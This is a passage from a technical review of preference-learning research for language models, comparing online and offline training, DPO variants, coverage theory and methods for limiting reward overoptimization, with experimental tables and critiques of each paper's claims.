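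They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. With all the rewards normalized to the same scale, the perfectly accurate model improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Even training on the true reward improved the policy more slowly at first than training on one of the imperfect models. In longer runs, the imperfect models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

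The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. On-policy accuracy uses responses from the initial policy, and off-policy accuracy uses the responses already in UltraFeedback.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 |
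| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only six reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to optimize. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy needn't be negatively correlated with improvement in general. Their theorem concerns policy gradient, whereas in best-of-N sampling a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the ranking matters.

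Another experiment used four public reward models with scores of 65.4, 74.5, 88.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. The best reward model to train with depended on the language model being trained, and it wasn't always the most accurate one. But accuracy still mattered. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the largest rise in the true reward. A benchmark score that ignores the starting policy can therefore help rule out a poor reward model, but it isn't a reliable way to choose among good ones.

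## Experiments comparing online and offline preference training

Coverage theory's best-known claim is that offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, needs broader coverage than online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses. Song and colleagues published a theorem showing this in June 2024, after several experiments had found that online methods did better. Tajwar and colleagues reported such results in April 2024, and Tang, Guo and colleagues reported more in May, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Song and colleagues cite both papers and offer the theorem as a possible explanation, so neither result counts as a successful prediction by the theory.

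In most of these experiments, a reward model, rather than people, labels the new responses generated during online training. The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model is fitted to the same human comparisons that the offline method uses, so its labels can't add information about what people prefer.

### Comparing methods at the same KL divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues compared policies with equal KL divergence from the starting model. They did not equalize the amount of computation, and online training used more because it has to fit an extra model and generate responses.

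The experiments replaced human annotators with a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters. It labeled the pairs in four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method first fitted a preference model of the same size to the labels, then repeatedly sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and used the fitted model to pick the winners. Both methods used the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, a relative of DPO. IPO pushes the gap between the winner's and the loser's log ratios toward a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps widening it.

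As KL divergence grew, the win rates of both methods rose and then fell, the usual pattern of overoptimization. Online training generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage, since the offline results came from a search over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

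### The shuffled-data test

Online training might outperform offline training because its data contain more varied responses. To test this, Tang, Guo and colleagues saved every labeled pair that an online run had generated and used the pairs for offline training. An offline run that takes the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, apart from hardware rounding errors. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset. The shuffled run had seen the same responses as the online run, so they concluded that coverage alone can't explain the gap.

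Shuffled data did, however, nearly close the gap on Chatbot Arena, and it matched online performance when the researchers replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. It also recovered more of the online advantage on two of three tasks as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Coverage may therefore matter more for large models than the main result suggests.

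The test also examines a different claim from the theorem's. Tang, Guo and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the variety of responses in the training data. In the theorem, both methods learn about rewards from the same data, and RLHF's advantage comes from its KL penalty on the current policy's own responses. Offline training on shuffled data still lacks that penalty. The result is strong evidence against the idea that online data are better because they are more varied, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

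Another of their tests fits the theorem quite well. They generated pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and trained a new offline policy on them. The new policy improved only slightly on the starting model even though the data covered a good policy well, so such coverage was not enough for IPO. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can fail without global coverage. Tang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the usual theory failed here because it assumes the data include every possible response.

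Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing the starting model's responses with those of an online policy after 800 steps gave much better results than pairing the online policy's responses from steps 800 and 4,000. A developer who can't train online can therefore get some of the benefit of online training by collecting comparisons on the starting model's responses.

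The remaining hypotheses explained the online advantage less well. Better ranking can't be the reason, because offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the original pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50 percent, yet the online policies produced better responses. Increasing policy size narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training only slowly.

### Lowering the probability of bad responses

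Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects of on-policy sampling from those of a "negative gradient", meaning that the loss explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. Comparisons of PPO with fine-tuning usually mix the two, because PPO has both and fine-tuning on winning responses has neither. DPO has only the negative gradient. They found that each feature helped and that their benefits were complementary, especially when good responses were unlikely under the reference policy.

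Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 1 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise, with a reward gap of 1. If we sample pairs from this policy and fine-tune on the winners, the good response makes up only about 1.5 percent of the training data, so even a perfect fit barely changes the policy. The exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 0.1 would give the good response 99.6 percent of the time. If we repeat the fine-tuning on fresh samples from each new policy and the labels remain accurate, the policy gives the good response more than half the time after twelve rounds.

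In this example, the reference policy covers the good response equally well under every method. The methods differ in how far one round of training moves the policy, and a bound on the exact optimum doesn't account for that. Tajwar and colleagues call the faster methods "mode-seeking" because these methods concentrate probability on some of the high-reward responses instead of raising the probability of all of them.

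### Adding an online penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) to test their theory's mechanism more directly. HyPO trains on the fixed comparisons with the DPO loss. It also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This requires no labels for the samples and no separate reward model. If DPO's weakness is that its loss ignores responses outside the dataset, the extra penalty should help.

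They tested it first on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower KL divergence is expected because HyPO penalizes it directly. The higher win rate is more informative, although the smaller model's gain is only about two standard errors. A larger β would also keep ordinary DPO closer to the reference policy, so a stricter test would compare the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang, Guo and colleagues did in their own comparison.

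These measurements also show how far training moved the models. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token. HyPO's 49 nats is still far too large to put a useful limit on probability ratios. Song and colleagues did not measure coverage itself.

For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0 percent before training, 28.4 percent after DPO and 30.7 percent after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

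On summarization, HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore miss part of the benefit of online RLHF. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one, an idea that became the starting point for a rival explanation.

### Checking may be easier than generating

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that online training works better when judging a response is simpler than writing a good one. Swamy and two of his coauthors had also worked on the coverage theorem.

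Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO provably have the same solutions, however poor the coverage, so there should be no gap between online and offline training. The conditions are that policies and reward models can express the same reward functions, that this class of functions is realizable, and that training finds the exact optimum. The coverage theorem reaches a different conclusion because it assumes a limit on the outputs of RLHF's reward model but not on DPO's implicit rewards.

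Their experiments kept the two methods as similar as possible. Both used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same human comparisons of summaries. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model, sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The loss uses only which response won, so differences in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found important for policy gradient, can't explain the results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against summaries written by people, with GPT-4o as the judge:

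| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Judging a path through a maze could be easier than finding one, because a reward model needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every square. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train the reward model but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then finds a good policy for that simple reward, using more computation but no more human data. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

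Several results fit this account. Reward models that score a whole response predicted held-out preferences better than those that add up token probabilities, even though both started from the same model and were trained on the same data. The whole-response models also picked better responses in best-of-N sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked responses about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network.

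Swamy and colleagues offer four reasons to doubt that coverage and regularization explain the whole gap between online and offline methods. Adding an online KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap. Some methods with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy perform well. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying close to the reference isn't very useful. The gap also appeared in their own experiments, even though both methods used the same regularizer.

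The last reason is weaker than it looks because the two runs applied that regularizer to different responses, and the coverage theorem depends on that difference. In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human dataset with pairs sampled from the starting model and labeled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the starting model then did about as well as offline DPO, so the source of the compared responses seems to account for much of the first round's advantage. A further online round starting from the DPO model still helped, which is harder to explain by the source of the responses.

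### Two tasks where checking is no easier

If the generation-verification explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as generating one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this prediction in two ways.

The first was to ask for two-word summaries, which require little planning. Offline DPO raised the starting model's win rate from 6.3 to 21.9 percent. An online round then added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for the 1.4B model on ordinary summaries.

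Coverage theory could have made the same prediction. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word summaries, compared with roughly 10²⁴⁹ summaries of 53 words. Shorter responses are easier to write, and the set of possible responses is easier to cover, so this result does little to distinguish between the explanations.

The other test used ordinary summaries but made them harder to judge. It scored each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words appear in the same order in a human-written summary. The reward model was not given the human summary, so judging perfectly would have required enough information to reproduce it, and a model with that information could have written the summary itself. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an online round scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

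This separates the explanations better because the number of possible responses doesn't shrink. But the reward model was probably less accurate on this task, which could remove the online advantage under almost any theory. A cleaner experiment would vary the difficulty of judging while holding coverage and reward-model accuracy fixed. Even so, the ROUGE-L result is among the few in this literature where researchers predicted the outcome and could easily have been wrong.

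### Does coverage improve from round to round?

Most coverage theorems treat coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how coverage changes when a model trains in rounds, each time on comparisons of its latest responses. They argue that each round brings the policy closer to the target, which improves its coverage of the target and so makes the next round's comparisons more informative.

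In their main setting, each response has d known features and training adjusts one weight per feature. The coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which the target policy's features vary at most C times as much as the sampling policy's in every direction. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target's, and C(r) the worst coefficient at that distance. After a round with n comparisons, the new distance is roughly

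r_new ≈ √( a × C(r) ), where a is proportional to 1/n.

If C(r) = e²ʳ, the paper's worst-case limit, and a = e⁻¹⁰, three online rounds reduce a starting distance of 5 to 1, then 0.018, then 0.007. An offline method that gets all three batches from the starting policy ends at about 0.58 because its coverage never improves.

In the worst case, the number of comparisons that offline learning needs to reach a distance ε grows as C/ε². On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R limits the size of the weights. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs 46,000, ignoring constant factors.

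Those constants are so large that, with 4,096 features and rewards of order 1, the paper's explicit formula requires at least tens of billions of comparisons per batch for every unit of C. The theorem therefore can't explain why on-policy training works with batches of ordinary size, although the mechanism behind the theorem might.

The theorem also assumes that every new comparison reflects the true preferences. In the experiments by Tang, Guo and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues, the new labels came from a model fitted to the original data. Improving coverage can bring the policy closer to the optimum for that model, but it can't correct the model's mistakes about what people prefer.

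Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summarization, using a small Pythia model and a larger reward model as the annotator. Win rate and reward rose over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's data, leveled off early and then got worse. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0 percent to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 percent. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 percent.

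These results agree with the theory, but the main experiments measured only win rates, reward scores and benchmark accuracy, so they don't show that coverage improved. The on-policy runs also received new labels in every round. On summarization, that gave them five times as many labeled pairs as the offline run, which could by itself explain much of their advantage. An offline run with the same number of labeled pairs, all from the starting model, would be a fairer comparison. Other researchers had reported the advantage of on-policy DPO well before the theorem.

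The paper's one advance prediction concerns repeated training rounds, not coverage. Kim and colleagues expected REBEL, a method that trains a policy to reproduce gaps in reward, to deteriorate over many rounds because it uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Over enough rounds, this resetting leads the policy to give only the highest-scoring response. REBEL's win rate fell from 43.8 percent in round three to 42.9 percent in round five, while a variant that corrects for earlier rounds kept improving, to 44.1 percent. However, the drop is small, and REBEL's β changed between the early and later rounds.

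Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend the same kind of resetting, but the two papers have different aims. Resetting helps a developer who wants the highest reward and trusts the reward model, but it overshoots for one who wants a particular balance between reward and closeness to the original model.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often makes both winning and losing responses less probable, although it looks as though it should make the winning ones more probable. Song and colleagues cite several earlier reports of this, including one by Pal and colleagues. Tang, Guo and colleagues found that winning responses from the original dataset lost probability in all of their runs, both online and offline, with the largest drop in offline training.

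DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. If the preferred response becomes 10 times less probable and the rejected one 1,000 times less probable, the gap grows by 4.6β and the loss falls. This doesn't explain why the preferred response so often becomes less probable.

One explanation, which Song and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, assumes that the winning responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's output. The average change in their log-probability is then exactly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy changes. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy's output more plausibly resembles the winning and losing responses combined. Under that assumption, only the combined average has to fall. With a KL divergence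 of 10 nats, winners could fall by 7 nats and losers by 13, or winners could rise by 2 while losers fell by 22.

Song and colleagues propose instead that the model may be extrapolating to better responses outside the dataset. Suppose three responses lie along a line in feature space and have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, but the dataset contains comparisons of only the first two. A linear model trained on those comparisons can still rank the third response highest. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the probability of the third response rises from 33 to 99 percent, and both responses in the dataset become less likely.

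They checked this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of winning responses while raising that of the best response, which was not in the data. They then ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, so that comparisons of one response gave no information about another. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good.

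Poor coverage can also make winning responses less likely, as in the four-response problem, where DPO moved probability to a bad response that nobody had compared. But in the online runs of Tang, Guo and colleagues, winning responses became less likely while the policy's win rate rose, so the fall is not evidence of failure by itself. To find out which case applies, a developer has to sample the trained model and have people judge its responses.

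| Prediction or explanation | Made before the data? | Result | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training needs broader coverage than online training (Song and colleagues) | No; experiments by Tajwar and colleagues and by Tang, Guo and colleagues came first | Online training usually did better; giving offline training the same responses in random order usually didn't close the gap | Faster learning from negative gradients and fresh samples; judging is easier than generating |
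| An online KL penalty should improve DPO (Song and colleagues) | Yes, in the same paper | Win rate on summaries rose by 4 to 6 points, but stayed below published PPO results | Ordinary DPO might do as well with a larger β |
| The online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating (Swamy and colleagues) | Yes, in the same paper | Only 1.3 points remained for two-word summaries, and none with ROUGE-L | Short responses are easier to cover; the reward model may have been less accurate with ROUGE-L |
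| Coverage improves with each round of on-policy training (Kim and colleagues) | The advantage of on-policy training was already known | Performance improved; the main experiments didn't measure coverage | On-policy runs received more labels |
| REBEL should deteriorate over many rounds (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, in the same paper | Win rate fell by 0.9 points after round three | A change in β; noise |
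| Winning responses lose probability because the model extrapolates to better ones (Song and colleagues) | No; earlier papers had reported the fall | The mechanism worked in a simulation with shared features | The loss rewards only the gap; the reference policy resembles the winners; probability moves to bad responses that the data don't cover |

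## Experiments on regularization and reward overoptimization

HyPO tried to improve DPO by applying a KL penalty to the model's own responses. The theory behind χPO suggests a more basic problem, that any KL penalty barely grows when a rare response becomes much more likely. If that is right, a chi-squared penalty or some other form of pessimism should reduce overoptimization. Researchers have tested this both during training and when choosing among a trained model's responses.

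### The shape of the curves

The standard description of overoptimization still comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study that used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It optimized policies against smaller reward models and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the results, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model:

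best-of-N sampling: gain in gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d (a − b log d).

The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − 1 + 1/N if no two responses tie. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, for example, the gold score peaks at about 43 responses and returns to its starting value at about 180,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that KL regularization does not produce pessimism.

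The gold model was also a neural network, so these curves show one reward model diverging from another. Later experiments showed a similar rise and fall with other measures of quality, including the win rates from Tang, Guo and colleagues in the previous section. Huang, Block and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. When they used a weak reward model to choose the highest-scoring of N responses, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising.

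DPO behaves similarly over repeated passes through its data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss didn't help much, because the win rate there was below its peak.

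### Why best-of-N has a best N

Huang, Block and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-N that first falls and then rises as N grows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses, R the reward range and C the comparator's coverage coefficient. Once N is larger than a multiple of C log(R/ε),

shortfall ≲ R C log(R/ε) / N + ε √N.

The first term is the risk that none of the N responses is as good as the comparator's. The second is the harm from errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as probable as it was under the reference policy, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The change-of-measure inequality then limits the effect of reward error to ε√N.

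This reproduces the rise and fall of the curves and implies that a more accurate reward model should allow a larger N. But it doesn't reproduce how slowly quality declines. Between N = 43 and N = 180,000, the second term grows 65-fold, while the fitted gold score falls only about in proportion to log N. Huang, Block and colleagues construct a problem in which the loss grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the theorem describes the hardest cases rather than typical ones.

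Dropping the logarithm, the two terms are equal at

N = (R C / ε)^(2/3).

With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the number of responses N is about 22 if the coverage C is 10, and about 460 if C is 1,000. A developer who doesn't know C therefore can't tell which N to use. The guarantee isn't useful in either case, because rewards range from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0.93 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. In the second case, N is also too small for the theorem to apply unless its unspecified constant is well below 1.

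A much better reward model makes the bound informative. With ε = 0.001, N is about 460 for C = 10 and 10,000 for C = 1,000, and the bounds are 0.04 and 0.2. Overestimating C then does less harm than underestimating it. Assuming C = 1,000 when it is really 10 raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.10, while assuming 10 when it is really 1,000 raises it from 0.2 to 2.2, which guarantees nothing. The best N can also differ from prompt to prompt, and Huang, Block and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins.

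For some problems with good average coverage, even the best N leaves a shortfall of at least roughly ε^(2/3), while another method could reach roughly ε. With ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001. The gap disappears when uniform coverage is also good, which matters for the experiments below.

### Pessimism without retraining

Huang, Block and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies a chi-squared penalty while choosing a response and leaves the language model unchanged.

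1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over the N responses equals β.
3. Give each response a weight of max(0, score − λ)/β. This is the factor by which the method aims to change its probability, so a response scoring below λ gets zero.
4. Go through a batch of responses, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, the largest weight possible. Return the first one accepted.

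If the method accepts no response, the algorithm in the theorem returns a fresh draw from the reference policy, whereas the version used in the experiments returns the highest-scoring response.

Suppose five responses score 0.2, four score 0.6 and one scores 1.0, and β = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.28. The responses scoring 0.2 get a weight of 0, those scoring 0.6 get 1.6 each, and the top response gets 3.6, which gives it a 36 percent chance of being returned. Best-of-10 would return it every time, as would pessimism with β = 0.04.

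The pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-N appears when N is large. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand is worthless but scores 1, while all the others correctly score 0.5. Best-of-10 returns a worthless response 1 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does. With β = 0.05, the pessimistic method returns one about 1.1 percent of the time, however large N becomes. It would return the rare response at the same low rate even if that response were excellent.

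The linear weights also reduce computation. This kind of sampling requires roughly as many responses as the largest factor by which the target policy can raise a response's probability. That factor is exponential in R/β under a KL penalty but only proportional to R/β under a chi-squared penalty, as explained in the section on proofs.

The guarantee has the same three terms as χPO's, ε√C + βC + ε²/β, and the best choice is again β = ε/√C. With ε = 0.1, the best β is 0.032 if C is 10 and 0.0032 if C is 1,000. The unknown coverage C still matters, but now for choosing β, and a developer can make N as large as the budget allows. If the guess for C is a hundred times too high or too low, the sum of the three terms is 3.7 times what it would be at the best β.

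### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, on harder problems from the MATH benchmark, and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used base models of up to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, and generated about 20,000 responses to each question. The table gives results for Mistral-7B as the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the base model. (A change of +50 would take accuracy from 40 to 60 percent.)

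| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

In their full results, pessimism had the higher average in 28 of 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model, and best-of-N in 15, with one tie, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Pessimism came out ahead in 20 of 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. This makes sense, because distrusting a reward model hurts performance when the reward model is reliable. For one GSM8K problem the researchers examined in detail, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a right answer, so a larger N could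 only help.

The comparison favors pessimism because of how the researchers chose β. Setting β from the theory requires knowing ε and C, so they tried a range of values and reported the best result. They describe no separate set of questions for choosing β. Best-of-N had a fixed N of 8,192, far past the point where its performance peaks with a weak reward model. The researchers acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned. A large enough β also reproduces the base model, so choosing β after seeing the results makes a large loss unlikely. A small enough β reproduces best-of-N, yet pessimism lost to it by ten points on GSM8K with ARMO-RM, so the search over β was apparently not exhaustive.

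The curves over N are stronger evidence. With β fixed, accuracy under pessimism stayed level or kept improving as N grew, apart from small dips at low β, while accuracy under best-of-N often declined. Pessimism reduced overoptimization across a fairly wide range of β, but eliminating it usually required tuning.

Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that a tuned best-of-N did so well because every answer was either right or wrong. The policy that keeps only the correct responses then raises all their probabilities by the same factor, so its average and uniform coverage coefficients are equal, and best-of-N already has a nearly optimal guarantee. Pessimism should have a larger advantage where quality varies by degree, as in grading whole proofs. They also tried the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, but with only 128 prompts and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to separate the methods.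 Their explanation fits the results but has not yet been tested directly.

### Chi-squared preference optimization against DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

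| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO is clearly harder to break. With β = 0.005, DPO's summaries became nearly worthless while χPO's still won about half the time. At the settings most people use for DPO (β = 0.05 and one epoch), the difference is well within the noise. χPO also deteriorated with long training, losing more than eight points between the first and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in their table differ by a factor of ten.

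As with HyPO, DPO with a larger β might have done as well, because χPO's extra penalty kept its policy much closer to the reference than DPO's at the same β. The theory's more distinctive claim is that χPO with its best β should beat DPO with its best β when coverage is poor. In the table, χPO's best setting gives 56.5 percent and DPO's gives 55.8 percent. This result doesn't contradict the theory, because nobody knows whether coverage was poor in this dataset.

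The theorem had little to do with the values of β in the experiment. Its fallback for a developer who doesn't know the coverage is a β proportional to

V e²ᴿ √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

For a model with 1 billion 16-bit parameters, assuming 100,000 comparisons, R = 1 and V = 2, this comes to about 5,000, which is 100,000 times the standard setting. A penalty this strong would prevent training from changing any response's probability by more than about 0.01 percent.

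### Pessimism from a divided dataset

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. That is often false. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues designed pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) for such cases.

PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a small add-on module on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. All the modules share one frozen language model, so the ensemble needs little extra memory. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it, after adjusting the members to a common scale. Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with no adjustment needed. The minimums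 are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the combined policy gives the responses 83, 17 and 0 percent, excluding the third even though the second member gave it 0.4.

One can sample from this policy exactly by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the example, this takes 1.7 tries on average. With real models, the members disagreed more as training continued, and the acceptance rate fell toward zero. Even with a limit of about 16 tries per response, evaluating a model took about 80 hours on one processor. The main experiments therefore took the minimum separately for each token, which reduced the evaluation time to about 1.25 hours.

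The theorem for PEPO depends only on the comparator's coverage under the distribution that actually produced the data, and using it doesn't require knowing that distribution. But it treats every response as a separate item, with nothing learned about one response from another. The required number of ensemble members is about

3.5 × log( number of prompts × (number of responses)² / δ ).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, that is more than 80,000 members, while the experiments used two to four. The bound also contains the square of the number of possible responses, so it is vacuous for any realistic dataset. Barla and colleagues prove a related result for the token-by-token version, but its error term can be larger because this version is even more cautious.

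The comparison used UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-70B judging each trained model's answers against those of its starting model. The table also includes DPO+SFT, the fine-tuning fix for DPO described in the section on proofs.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard error, but that error measures only variation between prompts. Each method had a single training run, and the researchers chose each method's best epoch after seeing the win rates. They report one value of β for each method, so the baselines might improve with tuning. In separate tests, PEPO's win rate leveled off where DPO's fell, including with a 34-billion-parameter model, if the ensemble was large enough. With too many members, the 7-billion-parameter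 models did worse because each member had fewer comparisons to learn from. This agrees with the theory, in which estimation error grows with L.

This study is also a partial independent check on χPO, because none of its authors had worked on that method. χPO clearly beat DPO+SFT on Mistral-7B and roughly tied with it on Llama-3-8B. The table doesn't include plain DPO, so it doesn't replicate the comparison with DPO on summaries. The reported gains for PEPO and inference-time pessimism come from the teams that invented those methods.

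Barla and colleagues also show that χPO can fail when its penalty uses the wrong distribution. In a problem with three responses, the best one made up 93 percent of the data but had a probability of only 0.00025 under the reference policy. The data covered it almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.08, but χPO's penalty was as strict as if the coefficient were 4,000. PEPO found the best response, but χPO didn't. More data wouldn't have fixed this. Even if χPO were given the exact average rewards, 1.5 for the best response and 1 for the others, its policy would give the best response only about 12 percent of the time at the experiment's β of 0.001.

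### How heavy are the tails of reward error?

The methods above limit the damage from reward errors without measuring the errors. Two other papers study error properties that determine how much regularization can help.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how often a reward model makes very large errors. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ on responses from the reference policy. An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats, but the reward model overrates its output by at least 1,000 on average. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that KL divergence could raise the average error by more than about 0.26. A chi-squared penalty would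 penalize the first policy heavily, because its coverage coefficient is about 10¹².

The paper proves a general version of this contrast. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies with a small KL divergence from the starting model reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward but are no better than that model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising the true reward. The researchers then searched for texts that get extreme scores from real reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails.

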